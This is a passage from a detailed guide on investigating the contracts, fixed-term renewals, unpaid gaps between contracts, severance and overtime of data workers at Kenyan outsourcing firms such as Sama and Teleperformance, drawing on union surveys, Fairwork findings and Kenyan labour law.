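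The EU's data protection authorities want that wording changed so that any finding of abuse depends on an abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A June draft from the member states' governments, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require the organisation to demonstrate that intention. The draft also treats a request as abusive if its aim is to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer might use this against a worker who is already suing it.

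EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. This helps workers, because a narrower definition would give firms more room to withhold employment records. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in mid-November, so the current access rules remain in force for now.

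### A reading checklist

| Term | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Full legal name on every document | Company register, payslips |
| Job title | Exact title and any grade | Tasks in a normal shift |
| Duration | Start, end, probation and renewal terms | Extensions and exit letters |
| Hours | Weekly hours and any power to add more | Rosters, attendance records |
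| Pay | Basic pay, allowances and bonus conditions | Payslips, bank statements |
| Duties | Listed tasks and who may change them | Job description, training records |
| Place | Workplace and any power to move the worker | Where the worker reported |
| Termination | Notice period and grounds | Dismissal letter, final payment |
| Secrecy | What is secret, for how long, and the remedies | Separate NDA, company policies |

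The employer's legal name can differ even between colleagues. The two Sama moderators worked at the same location, but one had papers from "Samasource Kenya Limited" and the other from "Samasource Kenya Private Limited". A third name, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, appears in reporting on the smart-glasses project. The names could belong to separate companies or to one company that changed its name, or there could be a drafting mistake. The company register's entries for the date of signature should show which, and it's worth checking them early because a claim against the wrong company can fail.

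Termination terms may change after probation, so both sets need recording. At Teleperformance, 15 days' notice was enough to end the job during probation.

The clauses on duration, hours, pay and place of work need the most evidence from outside the contract, because each lets the employer decide details later. For instance, the contracts allow extra hours and a change of workplace, and tie bonuses to targets they don't specify.

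### Job titles and duties

Teleperformance's papers listed one worker as a Swahili customer service representative, "grade A", and another as a customer service representative, "grade 1A", without defining either grade. The first worker moderated content and trained new staff as a "feel-good manager", work that involved exposure to potentially traumatic material. When hiring this worker, the firm had said the job would only involve translating text from a local language. The second worker answered calls for companies such as Zalando and also moderated content, so the title was accurate for part of the job.

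Sama used the title "Content Moderator" in the offer letter and the contract extension but not in the main contract. Someone who obtained only the main contract could have wrongly concluded that Sama had never used the title.

The clauses on duties were just as vague. Teleperformance's contracts referred to an attached job description, which the firm did not include in its replies, and allowed the worker's duties to be changed "at the discretion of management". Sama's contracts did not mention tasks, but one of the two Sama files contained a separate "scope of work", written in the language of customer service. The worker was to "assist our community" and "resolve inquiries empathetically". The term "content moderation" never appeared, and the nearest equivalents were phrases such as "monitoring reports of abuse on the site". The scope also required "cultural awareness of political and social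 situations", which suggests a more skilled job than the title of customer service representative does.

This scope of work contained no warning about violent or sexual material, or about psychological harm. A worker who later asks for counselling or compensation may first have to prove that moderation was part of the job. Tighanimine and colleagues warn that an inaccurate job title may make it harder to get suitable health support.

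Some of the wording may have an innocent explanation. The firm may use its call-centre titles for everyone, and a client may want its moderation project kept confidential. A missing warning in one document also doesn't prove that nobody warned the worker. The file with the scope of work included an induction training programme. An investigator should read such material and ask what recruiters said before concluding that the firm gave no warning.

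An investigator can show that a contract doesn't match the work by comparing its wording with a dated record of what the worker actually did, such as a training certificate, task instruction or performance review. The case would be much stronger if several colleagues had the same job title and did the same task that their contracts didn't disclose.

### Non-disclosure agreements

The two recovered NDAs come from Sama, which called them "mutual", meaning that each side promises to protect the other's confidential information. Tighanimine and colleagues, however, consider them disproportionate for an individual employee.

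Clause 1's definition of confidential information covers employee information, personally identifiable information and anything related to the company's operations, which is much wider than a client's data or trade secrets. Read literally, it could stop a moderator from telling a union how many hours she works or what accuracy score she has to reach. It could even cover the contract she obtained through an access request.

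Under clause 6, the duty of secrecy lasts for five years after the contract ends, so a moderator who left Sama in March 2023 would be bound until March 2028.

Clause 7 lets the company ask a court for an injunction, an order that would forbid the worker to disclose the information. Without this clause, a worker might expect at most a claim for money. The prospect of a court case can silence someone who cannot afford a lawyer, even if the company never sues.

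Firms have good reasons for some secrecy, because moderators see private posts and annotators may handle unreleased products. A confidentiality agreement limited to users' data and clients' technology would meet those needs without covering wages or working hours.

Courts can refuse to enforce the terms of an NDA, and Tighanimine and colleagues leave the analysis under Kenyan labour law to future research. The recovered papers contain no sign that Sama took either moderator to court. A worker should still get legal advice before publishing such documents. An investigator can reduce the risk by describing a clause instead of reproducing the page, and by leaving out client names.

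### What the documents prove

A signed contract is strong evidence of the powers an employer reserved for itself. If a clause lets management alter a worker's duties, the employer can hardly claim that the duties were fixed. But the clause doesn't show how often, if ever, management used that power. An investigator needs rosters, task logs, payslips or consistent accounts from several workers to establish that.

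The workers in this project reported staying until all tasks were finished when their team was short-staffed, and arriving at work only to learn that they had to go to another office. Their accounts fit the clauses, but they don't show how often this happened or how many colleagues it affected.

Four sets of contract papers from two firms cannot show what most data workers signed. All five workers had already spoken publicly about their conditions, and they chose which documents to share. This selection matters less than it would in a survey, because the employers wrote the clauses regardless of who received them. The same wording in contracts from several workers and periods would be good evidence that an employer used a standard form.

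The published analysis also needs checking for internal consistency. Tighanimine and colleagues attribute a series of ever shorter contract renewals at Sama to a worker labelled W3, but their table places W3 at Teleperformance, where they say this worker had a three-month contract. They later describe the same renewals as those of a Sama worker, so the worker label is probably wrong and the employer right. Until they correct it, the finding is best cited as the experience of one unidentified Sama worker.

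## Contract length, renewal and unpaid gaps between contracts

A fixed-term contract ends on a set date unless the employer renews it. Fairwork found that, in October 2025, Sama still offered its data workers no permanent contracts, even after several years of service. To judge how secure such a job is, an investigator has to find out why the firm chose the end date and what usually happens to workers when their contracts end.

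### How a client's order becomes an end date

At Sama in 2025, the sequence was roughly as follows:

1. The client orders a quantity of work, which gives the project an expected length.
2. Sama recruits workers on training contracts of at most ten days, then moves them to standard contracts.
3. It sets the end date to fit the project. Sama gave Fairwork evidence that workers on long projects had contracts at least as long as the project, which was not always so in 2023.
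4. Supervisors measure each worker against targets. One worker told Fairwork that missing them can bring a formal warning, and that repeated misses can lead to a meeting with the personnel department.
5. As the end date approaches, the firm decides whether to renew. It considers how much work it has and how well the worker has scored.
6. A worker with a renewal gets a new end date. A worker without one leaves or goes on the bench, the unpaid wait for another contract.

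Tighanimine and colleagues recovered a one-year Teleperformance contract that "may or may not be renewed based on business needs/performance". A good record therefore doesn't guarantee renewal, because workers can't control how much work a client orders.

An investigator can often tell why a worker's contract wasn't renewed by comparing the worker with colleagues on the same project. If the firm let everyone go in the same month, it had probably run out of work. If it renewed most contracts and dropped a few, the workers it dropped should have lower scores. If they don't, retaliation for complaints is one possible explanation.

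### Who bears the risk of losing a client

Sama says it ends jobs because clients change their plans. TechCabal reported that when the company announced mass redundancies in April 2026, its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, said that "client programmes evolve" and called this standard in the industry. An outsourcing firm that loses an order loses the income that paid for the work, and few firms could keep a thousand idle workers on the payroll for long.

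Contracts that last as long as the project are better for workers than shorter ones, because workers don't risk losing the job while the work continues. But they pass the client's uncertainty on to the worker. A firm with several clients can move staff between projects and get through a month with little work, while a worker normally has one job and few savings.

Changing demand is also a weaker argument for short contracts when someone has worked for the same firm for years. A man whom Fairwork calls David had been at Sama since 2021 on a series of fixed-term contracts. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman, called Grace, who had worked for Sama for over a decade. Individual projects may have ended, but the firm evidently kept needing people like them.

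Short contracts make a worker's job less secure even when the firm renews most of them. Suppose a firm renews 90% of its contracts and each decision is independent. A worker on three-month contracts needs seven renewals to complete two years, and has a 0.9⁷, or 48%, chance of getting them all. A worker on one-year contracts needs only one renewal and has a 90% chance. A firm's renewal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the length of its contracts.

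### What the union's questionnaire found

Pidoux and colleagues asked workers how long their contracts lasted, and 63 people answered.

| Contract length | Workers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 15 | 24% |
| 3–6 months | 5 | 8% |
| 6–12 months | 22 | 35% |
| More than 12 months | 14 | 22% |
| No contract | 7 | 11% |

Fifty-five people answered a question about renewals. Twenty had received three or more, four had received two, 14 had received one and 13 had received none. The other four did not know. In answer to a separate question, 47 of 63 people listed sudden contract termination among the problems they had faced, though most of the sample had already lost their jobs.

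Of the 20 people with three or more renewals, 18 had worked at Sama, as had 14 of the 15 with contracts of less than three months. The questionnaire therefore doesn't support the claim that such short contracts are normal across the industry.

Sama workers also made up 71% of the people who named an employer. If very short contracts had been equally common everywhere, about 11 of the 15 people who had them would still have come from Sama. The actual number was 14, which suggests that Sama used them more than the other employers in the sample did, but the difference is only about three people. Of the 13 people who never had a renewal, ten had worked at Sama, close to the nine or so expected from its share of the sample. The other three had worked at Majorel.

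Some of the answers are hard to interpret. A person who had six contracts of different lengths could have given the length of the first, the last or all six combined. A contract of exactly three months fits better under "3–6 months", so the count of 15 may leave out three-month contracts, which were among those Sama workers described most often in 2023. "More than 12 months" could mean a two-year contract or a permanent job. Some of the seven people who reported no contract may have signed one without receiving a copy, or worked through a task platform.

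The renewal figures are just as ambiguous without the contract lengths. Three renewals add up to four months' work if each contract lasted a month, but four years' if each lasted a year. The figures also don't show whether the contracts followed one another directly or were separated by months without work. A better questionnaire would collect the start and end date of every contract, so that an investigator could calculate the lengths, the number of renewals and the gaps.

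### What the recovered contracts add

Even a one-year contract can give a worker little security. In the contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered, the Teleperformance worker with a one-year term was on probation for the first six months. During that time the firm had to give only 15 days' notice, so for half the contract the worker could count on only about two weeks' more work. Another Teleperformance worker had a three-month contract with one month's probation.

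One worker at Sama had a one-year contract that was renewed twice for a year each time. After those three years, the worker was given a one-week contract, followed by a three-month extension. Tighanimine and colleagues see the one-week contract as a way to show workers that they are disposable. It could also have been a stopgap while Sama waited for a client's decision, particularly if it dates from early 2023, when the firm was closing its moderation business. The dates on the extension letters, and whether colleagues received the same terms, would help to show which explanation is right.

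Some workers in that project also had to train new colleagues. They took this as a sign that the firm could easily replace them, which discouraged them from complaining. Training newcomers, an ordinary duty in a secure job, can feel like a threat to someone whose contract is about to end.

Until Fairwork's 2025 assessment, Sama's template for trainee contracts allowed the firm to extend them verbally. This created an at-will contract, which either side can end at any time. Sama removed the clause and told Fairwork that in practice it puts every extension in writing. A worker who has only a verbal extension should confirm it by email or text message the same day, to create a dated record.

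### The bench

According to Fairwork, people on the bench have reached the end of their contract and get no wages or benefits while they wait for more work. One worker called it "a sort of workplace purgatory". Some workers also told Fairwork that people could be benched for speaking out. If so, benching is a punishment as well as a result of low demand, but Fairwork did not measure how often either happened.

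Workers describe waits with no fixed limit. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) quotes a former moderator, Lilian, who repeatedly went on the bench for months at a time and struggled to pay for rent and food. Another worker at the same firm, Vivian, was never called back. AlgorithmWatch describes their employer only as a large American outsourcing firm in Nairobi. It found its interviewees through direct contact and a survey that circulated in Telegram and WhatsApp groups. Their accounts are good evidence that long waits happen, but not of how long the average wait is.

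Whether someone on the bench may take another job depends on whether the old contract has ended. Fairwork describes it as ended, so the worker should normally be free to work elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch describes an unpaid suspension in which workers remain "on call", which in effect keeps them from looking for other work. A worker kept on call may have a claim to wages or notice if the contract is still running, but if it has ended, the firm is asking someone it no longer employs to stay available.

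Even without a formal ban, a worker who takes another job between contracts may be unavailable when the firm calls, and may lose the place to someone who waited. AlgorithmWatch also mentions non-compete clauses, which forbid people to work for a rival, but Tighanimine and colleagues do not list one among the clauses they analysed. An investigator should ask for the wording of any such clause, and whether anyone who took other work between contracts could return.

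Rehired workers regain some rights but not the pay they lost between contracts. In 2025, Sama changed its leave policy so that workers it rehires in Kenya qualify for paid sick leave immediately if they had previously completed at least two consecutive months of service; in Uganda, the requirement is one month. This helps because a worker who had to qualify again after every gap could fall ill several times a year and get no sick pay. The change does not help workers who fall ill between contracts.

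AlgorithmWatch links the bench to what researchers call a "regime of entrapment". Recruiters present data work as a way into the technology industry, and workers accept insecure conditions in the hope of a career. They then find it hard to leave because they have gained no recognised qualification. One accounting graduate had spent eight years in data work. Another worker said he had many CVs tailored to online tasks but effectively "no CV". "Entrapment" fits people who stay because they have no alternative, but long service alone does not prove it, since some may stay because the job is better than others they could get. Asking former workers what jobs they applied for and why employers turned them down would help to tell the difference.

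The bench leaves few traces in a firm's records, because a person without a contract may not appear on the payroll. To document it, an investigator should record:

- the last paid day and the first paid day of the next contract
- any message about returning or staying available
- whether medical cover and access to the firm's systems continued
- any work the person turned down while waiting

### Severance when a contract runs out

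Severance pay is money an employer pays a worker who loses a job through no fault of their own. Fairwork's standard calls for it both when a firm ends a job because it no longer needs the work and when it does not renew a fixed-term contract. Sama pays no severance when it does not renew a contract. At a meeting about the end of a contract, a worker may bring a colleague but not a union officer or other outside representative.

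In Kenya, workers can lose a lot of money if their contracts expire instead of ending in redundancy. Section 40 of the Employment Act 2007 sets minimum terms for redundancy, including a month's notice or a month's wages instead, and severance of 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Suppose two colleagues have each worked for a firm for four years when their client leaves. If one has six months left on her contract and the firm makes her redundant, she should receive at least 60 days' pay as severance. If the other's contract expires that week, a firm with Sama's policy will pay him no severance. An employer that expects to lose a client can therefore save money by letting contracts run out.

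Rolling contracts, a series of short fixed-term contracts with the same employer, can also reduce severance in a redundancy. If the firm counts only the current contract, someone on a six-month term has not completed a year of service. The worker would have to argue that the contracts formed one continuous job, and unpaid gaps between them could make that harder. Keeping every contract and payslip, even from years when nothing went wrong, can help the worker make that case.

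### Meta's withdrawal from Sama in 2026

In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate recordings and that the company was not very open about how it stored and used them. Grace was working on Meta's AI products for Sama at the time. She told Arends that Meta emptied the workers' queues around midnight on the day of publication, and that a search for the leaker followed.

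On 16 April, Sama sent out the 1,108 redundancy notices, equal to about a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork reported in 2025. Sama said it had received formal notice from Meta and had tried to keep the work. It could not secure an extension, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*.

Grace gave Arends a more specific reason, saying staff had heard that Meta left because of the Swedish report. The timing makes this plausible, but the redundancies came about two months after the report, and her account of the reason is second-hand. Her account of the empty queues is more reliable because she saw them herself. Neither Meta nor Sama responded to Arends's request for comment. Meta's termination letter and task-queue records would be much stronger evidence of what happened.

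It is also unclear how many of the 1,108 had worked for Meta. Capital FM reported that most were on the discontinued programme, while Sama's statement, quoted in TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi*, refers to "a significant number". Sama would need to explain separately why it dismissed the others and how it chose them. Sama's total of 1,108 covers "current employees", so it presumably leaves out anyone on the bench waiting for more work from Meta.

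Sama said it was following Section 40, but Capital FM's report of the notice gives neither a leaving date nor any sums. The news site Liners (2026) reported that the redundancies would take effect later in April. If so, the workers had at most two weeks' warning, and Sama would have owed them a month's wages in place of notice. For someone with ten completed years of service, like Grace, the legal minimum severance would be 150 days' pay if Sama counted all of those years. Workers' final payslips would show whether Sama had counted their full service.

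The two sides also describe the other support differently. In Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*, Alwala says staff had always had full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners. She also promised help with the transition, according to allAfrica. Grace said the firm offered only "wellness", meaning access to counsellors, whom she did not trust because they spent their lunch breaks with senior managers. Grace may not have known about everything Sama offered, but support is of little use to staff who don't know about it or don't trust it.

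A later ruling may be of some help to a worker who wants to challenge the redundancy. *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs* (Ndege, 2026) reports that the ruling made layoffs legally harder for employers to justify. The case did not concern Sama, which could argue that losing a major client is a much stronger reason than an internal reorganisation. That argument would be less convincing if the worker had not been on the Meta project.

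In November, Perrigo reported that Sama was winding down, citing lawsuits. The loss of Meta's contract, one of Sama's largest in Nairobi, may also have contributed. Anyone to whom Sama still owes wages, notice pay or severance is now a creditor and should submit a claim before the firm distributes its remaining assets.

The case also shows that a worker whose contract is as long as the client's order can still lose the job early if the client cancels. Better protection would require the client to give the outsourcing firm several months' notice, or to pay towards severance when it leaves early. An auditor should therefore ask to see the termination clauses in both the client's contract and the worker's.

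### A test for serial insecurity

A fixed-term contract can be reasonable when a firm needs extra people for a single order or to cover parental leave, or when a worker wants a job for only a few months. Serial insecurity begins when the firm still needs the work done but keeps the worker on one short contract after another.

Fairwork's standard, a useful starting point, requires contracts at least as long as the project and the option of a permanent contract after three years of consistent short-term employment. But a firm could satisfy the rule on project length with a string of six-month projects, and a worker on one-month contracts would have to sign 36 of them before qualifying for a permanent one. Employers might also cite unpaid gaps to claim that the employment had not been consistent.

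A stricter test begins with a timeline of each worker's contracts, projects and gaps, and then asks the questions below.

| Question | Reasonable fixed term | Serial insecurity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the work end when the contract did? | Yes, or within a few weeks | The same work continued | Client orders, task queues |
| How long has the person worked there in total? | About as long as one project | Years, across several projects | All contracts, payslips |
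| Were there gaps? | None, or the firm paid for them | Unpaid waits before rehiring | Login records, bank statements |
| When did the worker learn about renewal? | Weeks before the end date | In the last days, or afterwards | Emails, extension letters |
| What explained the decision? | Lack of work or known criteria | No reason, or a recent complaint | Scores, list of renewals |
| What did the worker receive at the end? | Notice and severance | Only wages already due | Final payslip |

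The answers to the first two questions should count most. If the firm needed the work throughout and the same person kept doing it, the end dates did not reflect a temporary need. The other answers show how much the arrangement harmed the worker. Late notice of a renewal may be an oversight if it happens once, but not if a whole team gets it every three months.

An annotator who labels street scenes for one client on eight three-month contracts, with two unpaid gaps of six weeks each, is attached to the project for 27 months, is unpaid for three of them and never has more than three months' work ahead of her. If the client's orders continued throughout, the firm could have offered her a contract for the whole period, or at least for a year at a time. If the firm hires a colleague for nine months to label crop photographs for a single season, his contract is a reasonable fixed term, even though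 it is shorter than her total service, provided the project ends on time and he receives notice and severance.

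## Overtime and unpaid working time

A data worker who spends 50 hours a week on the job may have agreed to 50 hours, or her week may include paid overtime, unpaid overtime or compulsory activities that the firm doesn't count as work. Surveys often report all of these as "long hours", but her claims against her employer differ in each case.

| Situation | Example | What to establish |
|---|---|---|
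| Long contracted hours | The contract sets a 48-hour week | Whether the law allows it |
| Paid overtime | She labels images for two extra hours and the payslip includes them | The rate, and whether she could refuse |
| Unpaid overtime | She labels images for two extra hours and gets nothing | Why she stayed, and who knew |
| Unpaid required activities | A team meeting starts 15 minutes before the paid shift | Whether she had to attend |

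### Kenyan limits on hours

The main limits are in *The Regulation of Wages (General) Order, 1982* (Kenya Law, 1982), which covers employees outside farming. A normal working week has at most 52 hours over six days, or 60 hours for night work. Employers must pay one and a half times the normal hourly rate for overtime, and double on a rest day or public holiday. Normal hours and overtime together may not exceed 116 in any two consecutive weeks, or 144 for night work. Employees are entitled to one full rest day a week, although a worker and an employer can agree to postpone it.

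Cant and colleagues describe the Kenyan limit as 58 hours a week, but the rule is 116 hours over two consecutive weeks. A 60-hour week is therefore lawful if the worker does no more than 56 hours in the week before and the week after. One Sama worker told them of working 60 hours or more a week. Two such weeks in a row on day shifts would break the limit.

The order sets no daily maximum for adults, and WageIndicator's *Compensation and Working Time* also notes that normal daily hours are not clearly defined. Pidoux and colleagues refer to an eight-hour standard in national labour law, but their source for Kenya is a guide on the website Rivermate. A 52-hour week spread over five days comes to 10 hours and 24 minutes a day. A lawful week in Kenya can therefore be 12 hours longer than the International Labour Organization's 40-hour standard, which Fairwork applies in countries without a limit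 of their own.

The point at which overtime begins is less clear for someone whose contract sets 45 hours. The order requires overtime pay beyond "the normal number of hours per week" but sets only a maximum of 52 for that number. The worker can argue that her normal week is 45 hours, while the employer might argue that nothing extra is due before the 53rd. An investigator should therefore report both the hours above 45 and the hours above 52.

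The hourly rate also needs checking. For staff on a monthly salary, the order sets a minimum hourly rate of 1/225 of the basic minimum monthly wage. The divisor matches a 52-hour week, since 52 × 52 ÷ 12 is about 225. Someone on a 45-hour week works about 195 hours a month. If her employer divides her salary by 225, overtime at one and a half times that rate is only 1.3 times what she earns in an ordinary hour.

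Under the *Labour Institutions Act* (Kenya Law, 2007), the terms of a wages order replace any contract terms that are worse for the worker. The Act also counts as working time all the time an employer requires someone to be on its premises, except normal meal times in a place where nobody is working. This should include compulsory meetings and time spent waiting for a client to refill an empty queue.

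This rule doesn't help people while they work from home. It also applies only to occupations that a wages order covers. The general order's conditions apply to "all employees", but its job definitions don't mention data work, so an employer could dispute whether it covers data workers.

### What the union's questionnaire shows

Pidoux and colleagues asked how many hours a day workers' contracts required and how many they actually worked.

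| Hours per day | In the contract | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 1 | 3 |
| 6–8 | 33 | 21 |
| More than 8 | 27 | 38 |
| Total answers | 61 | 62 |

Most of the 38 people who worked more than eight hours a day may have been working their contracted hours, since 27 people had contracts for more than eight hours a day. The figure of 38 alone therefore doesn't support the conclusion by Pidoux and colleagues that overtime is routine. Someone contracted for 45 hours over five days works nine hours a day without any overtime. Spread over six days, the same 45 hours would be seven and a half hours a day, which falls in the band below.

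Daily hours can also hide overtime. Someone who works eight hours a day, seven days a week, works 56 hours without a rest day but would still tick "6–8".

Comparing each person's contracted hours with the hours they said they worked gives stronger evidence. Of the 24 Sama workers whose contracts set six to eight hours a day, 11 said they worked more than eight. They were probably working beyond their contracts, unless the firm had fitted the same weekly hours into fewer days. At Majorel, eight of the ten who answered had contracts for six to eight hours, and most people there worked within that range.

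The bands don't show how far the 11 went over, which could be ten minutes or four hours. Some may also have counted an unpaid meal break. In the project's meetings, a manager described nine-hour days with breaks totalling an hour, and a moderator described nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes. Both could have ticked "more than 8", although the manager worked eight hours and the moderator nearly nine.

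The answers also don't show whether Sama paid for the extra time. A future survey could settle most of this by asking workers how many days they worked in the past week, when their last shift started and finished, how long their breaks were and what overtime, if any, was on their latest payslip.

### Clauses that allow extra hours

The contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered let both firms lengthen the working week. Teleperformance set a week of 45 to 48 hours and could require more "based on business requirements". The quoted clause sets no upper limit and does not require the worker's consent. It also doesn't mention pay, so it doesn't prove that the extra hours were unpaid, although Tighanimine and colleagues describe them as unpaid in their discussion.

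Sama's wording was harsher. Moderators had to devote themselves fully to the job in working hours, and the firm could also require them to work "at such other times as may be necessary" for no extra money. Their normal week was 45 hours, so on paper Sama could require them to work longer without paying for the extra hours.

Under Kenyan law, a worker who signed such a clause can still claim overtime pay for hours beyond the legal normal week, and the limit of 116 hours in two weeks still applies. The clause probably matters most between the 45th and 52nd hours, where the employer can argue that the wages order requires no overtime pay. It may also discourage workers who don't know the law from asking for money they are owed.

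During Fairwork's 2025 assessment, Sama removed wording from its contract templates that allowed unpaid work beyond standard hours. The stated reason was that the firm already paid for overtime in practice. Workers' complaints about unpaid time could also be true, because a firm can pay for every hour of overtime a supervisor approves and still not pay for unrecorded work, such as an evening spent correcting tasks. Payslips from before the change that list overtime would support Sama's account. A new template doesn't by itself alter contracts already signed, so an investigator should check which version a worker has.

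### How unpaid work arises without an order

In 2023, Sama workers told Cant and colleagues that they stayed after their shifts or worked at weekends to meet targets. Sama then began to monitor overtime and limited the week to 45 hours, or 58 with overtime. In the 2025 assessment, some workers still described pressure to do unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal. In many cases, though, workers stay late without a supervisor threatening them or even asking them to.

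A high target can be enough to cause overtime. Cant and colleagues describe a woman they call Abbo, an annotator at Sama's centre in Gulu, Uganda. Her project began in 2019 with a target of 500 tasks a day, which later rose to 800. Over an eight-hour day, the increase cut the average time for each task from 58 seconds to 36. The new target may have been reasonable if the tasks had become simpler or the software faster. If not, someone who needed 45 seconds per task would have had to work ten hours to meet it.

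Abbo said client demand had kept her working seven days a week, from 7:40 am to 6 pm, for over a year. If she had an hour's break each day, that is about 65 hours a week. Kenyan limits do not apply in Uganda, but her case shows that a survey asking only about daily hours would miss much of the problem.

Meetings and rework on rejected tasks take time away from new tasks. Suppose a target assumes nine hours of labelling in a nine-hour shift, but the worker spends 30 minutes in a meeting and 45 minutes on rework. She is then 75 minutes behind, and if she stays late to catch up, someone reading the record may conclude that she was slow.

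Fairwork's interviewees said that rework, meetings, wellness sessions and time spent trying to meet targets could go unpaid. Sama responded by changing its overtime policy. According to Fairwork's summary, working time now includes compulsory activities "such as meetings, wellness sessions, and delays beyond the worker's control", and Sama promised to pay for all of it. Rework is not among those examples, so the policy itself and a payslip from a week with a lot of rework would help show whether Sama pays for it.

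Sama's automated targets, which the firm introduced at about the same time, are supposed to fit standard working hours. Whether they do depends on which hours the system counts. Suppose each member of a team completes 450 tasks in ten hours, but the system records only the nine paid hours. It will calculate a rate of 50 tasks an hour instead of 45, and the next day's target will again take ten hours to meet. A target equal to the team's average also leaves roughly half the team below it, even if everyone works hard.

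Staff shortages lead to overtime more directly. When the moderators in Tighanimine and colleagues' project had to clear the queue for a short-staffed team, they sometimes stayed until after public transport had stopped. The firm required them to stay, and messages from those evenings may prove it.

Automated scoring can make workers reluctant to stop. The moderators who spoke to AlgorithmWatch in 2026 described software that measured their tasks per hour, accuracy and idle time. Their employer used the scores to decide on shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. Vivian, one of the moderators, said even a small drop in productivity could affect all three. Another, Aman, had to make quick decisions about ambiguous posts on the war in Tigray, his home region, and said this hurt his scores and bonuses. A worker in his position could protect a score by skipping breaks or staying late. The moderators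 in Tighanimine and colleagues' project never saw their scores, so they could not tell when they had done enough.

Short contracts add to the pressure. Cant and colleagues found that Sama workers who were behind on their targets knew they had to catch up before their contracts ended. Those who didn't catch up risked an unpaid spell on the bench.

Fairwork's interviews are good evidence that some required activities at Sama went unpaid, because the interviewees described their own work and Sama changed its policy on several of the points they raised. The policy changes are not an admission, and the interviews do not show how much pay people lost.

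AlgorithmWatch's testimonies are weaker evidence. They plausibly explain why people work longer than they have to, but give no figures for hours. They also cannot count as confirmation from a second company, because the unnamed employer could be a firm that other studies already cover.

An employer may answer that people stayed by choice, perhaps to earn a bonus. One way to test this is to look at colleagues who went home on time. If they usually met their targets and had their contracts renewed, the extra hours look more voluntary. If almost nobody could meet the target within the shift, the employer was in effect requiring overtime.

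### Records that can prove the hours

No single record covers a whole working day, so an investigator needs several.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Login and building access records | When the worker arrived, started and left | Breaks, and idle time on an open account |
| Task logs | When she submitted each item | Meetings, waiting and training |
| Rosters | The shift the firm planned | Late changes and overruns |
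| Messages and calendar invitations | Requests to stay, and compulsory meetings | Spoken instructions |
| Payslips | The overtime the firm paid for | Time that nobody recorded |

Kenyan courts have accepted records of this kind. In *H. Young & Company (E.A) Limited v Okoth & another* (Kenya Law, 2025), workers at the company's Olkaria IV site claimed overtime and produced the company's own clock-in and clock-out reports and a calculation of what it owed them. The company argued that they arrived early and left late because they were waiting for its transport. It also pointed out that they had no notices telling them to work overtime. The Court of Appeal found the transport explanation not credible and upheld an award of 942,000 shillings. A collective agreement had set an eight-hour day and the overtime rates, which made the calculation easier than it would be for most data workers.

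A worker can sometimes win an overtime claim without any records. In *Baruk v Board of Management St Georges High School* (Kenya Law, 2024), a night watchman testified that he had worked from 6 pm to 6 am. The school produced no work records, and its principal said some had been stolen. The labour court awarded the watchman 849,700 shillings for four hours of overtime a day over almost ten years. But an employer's missing records do not guarantee that a worker will win. The school could cite earlier decisions in which the Court of Appeal had rejected overtime claims for lack of proof, including one for 5,184 hours.

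Employers must also keep records. According to Sheriaplex's *Section 10 of Employment Act CAP 226*, a written contract must state the hours of work, and the employer must keep those particulars for five years after the job ends. Sheriaplex's *Section 74 of Employment Act CAP 226* adds weekly rest days to the required records. Under the Labour Institutions Act, employers must also have records showing that they comply with a wages order, and must keep them for at least three years after the last entry.

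Teleperformance deletes attendance records after 12 or 20 months, which is hard to reconcile with the three-year rule unless the firm keeps the same information elsewhere, such as in payroll records. A worker whose attendance records have been deleted can ask for the payroll data and cite the rule.

### How to reconstruct a week

1. Choose the weeks by a fixed rule, such as the second week of every month. A worker asked to pick a week will probably remember the worst one.
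2. Enter the contracted hours and the rostered shift for each day.
3. Find the first and last evidence of required activity, which may be a meeting and not a task.
4. Subtract the breaks in which the worker was really free to stop.
5. Compare the weekly total with the contract, the legal limits and the payslip.
6. Ask the worker about any gaps or contradictions, then give the employer a chance to respond if this won't expose the worker.

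In this invented example, Amina labels images at a delivery centre in Nairobi. Her contract sets a 45-hour week over five days, from 8:00 to 18:00 with an unpaid one-hour lunch.

| Day | Present | Break | Worked | Evidence for the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7:45–18:00 | 60 min | 9 h 15 min | Invitation to a compulsory meeting at 7:45 |
| Tuesday | 8:00–19:30 | 60 min | 10 h 30 min | Task log with rework until 19:28 |
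| Wednesday | 8:00–18:00 | 60 min | 9 h | None |
| Thursday | 8:00–20:00 | 30 min | 11 h 30 min | Message asking the team to clear the queue; tasks during lunch |
| Friday | 8:00–18:45 | 60 min | 9 h 45 min | Rota for a compulsory wellness session at 18:00 |
| Saturday | 9:00–12:00 | None | 3 h | Building access record and task log |

Amina worked 53 hours, eight more than her contract required. Her payslip includes two hours of overtime for Thursday evening, which leaves six hours unpaid. She spent two and a half of these on the meeting, the rework and the wellness session, and the other three and a half on ordinary labelling, on Saturday and during Thursday's lunch.

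Her claim is strongest for the activities she had to attend and for Thursday's lunch, which the task log shows she worked through. The investigator still has to find out why she came in on Saturday. If she was catching up on a target that nobody could meet in 45 hours, her case is good. If Saturday was her normal rest day, she could also claim double pay for it.

Amina's 53 hours are only one hour more than the normal legal week, and she could work another 63 the following week before reaching the two-week limit. An inspector who checked only for breaches of the legal maximum might therefore find nothing wrong, even though her employer had not paid her for most of a working day.

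### Common errors

Counting breaks as work is probably the most common mistake. Amina was at the centre for ten hours on Wednesday but worked nine. The opposite mistake is to subtract an hour automatically, which would have hidden the half hour of her break that she lost on Thursday. Task logs usually show whether someone stopped for lunch.

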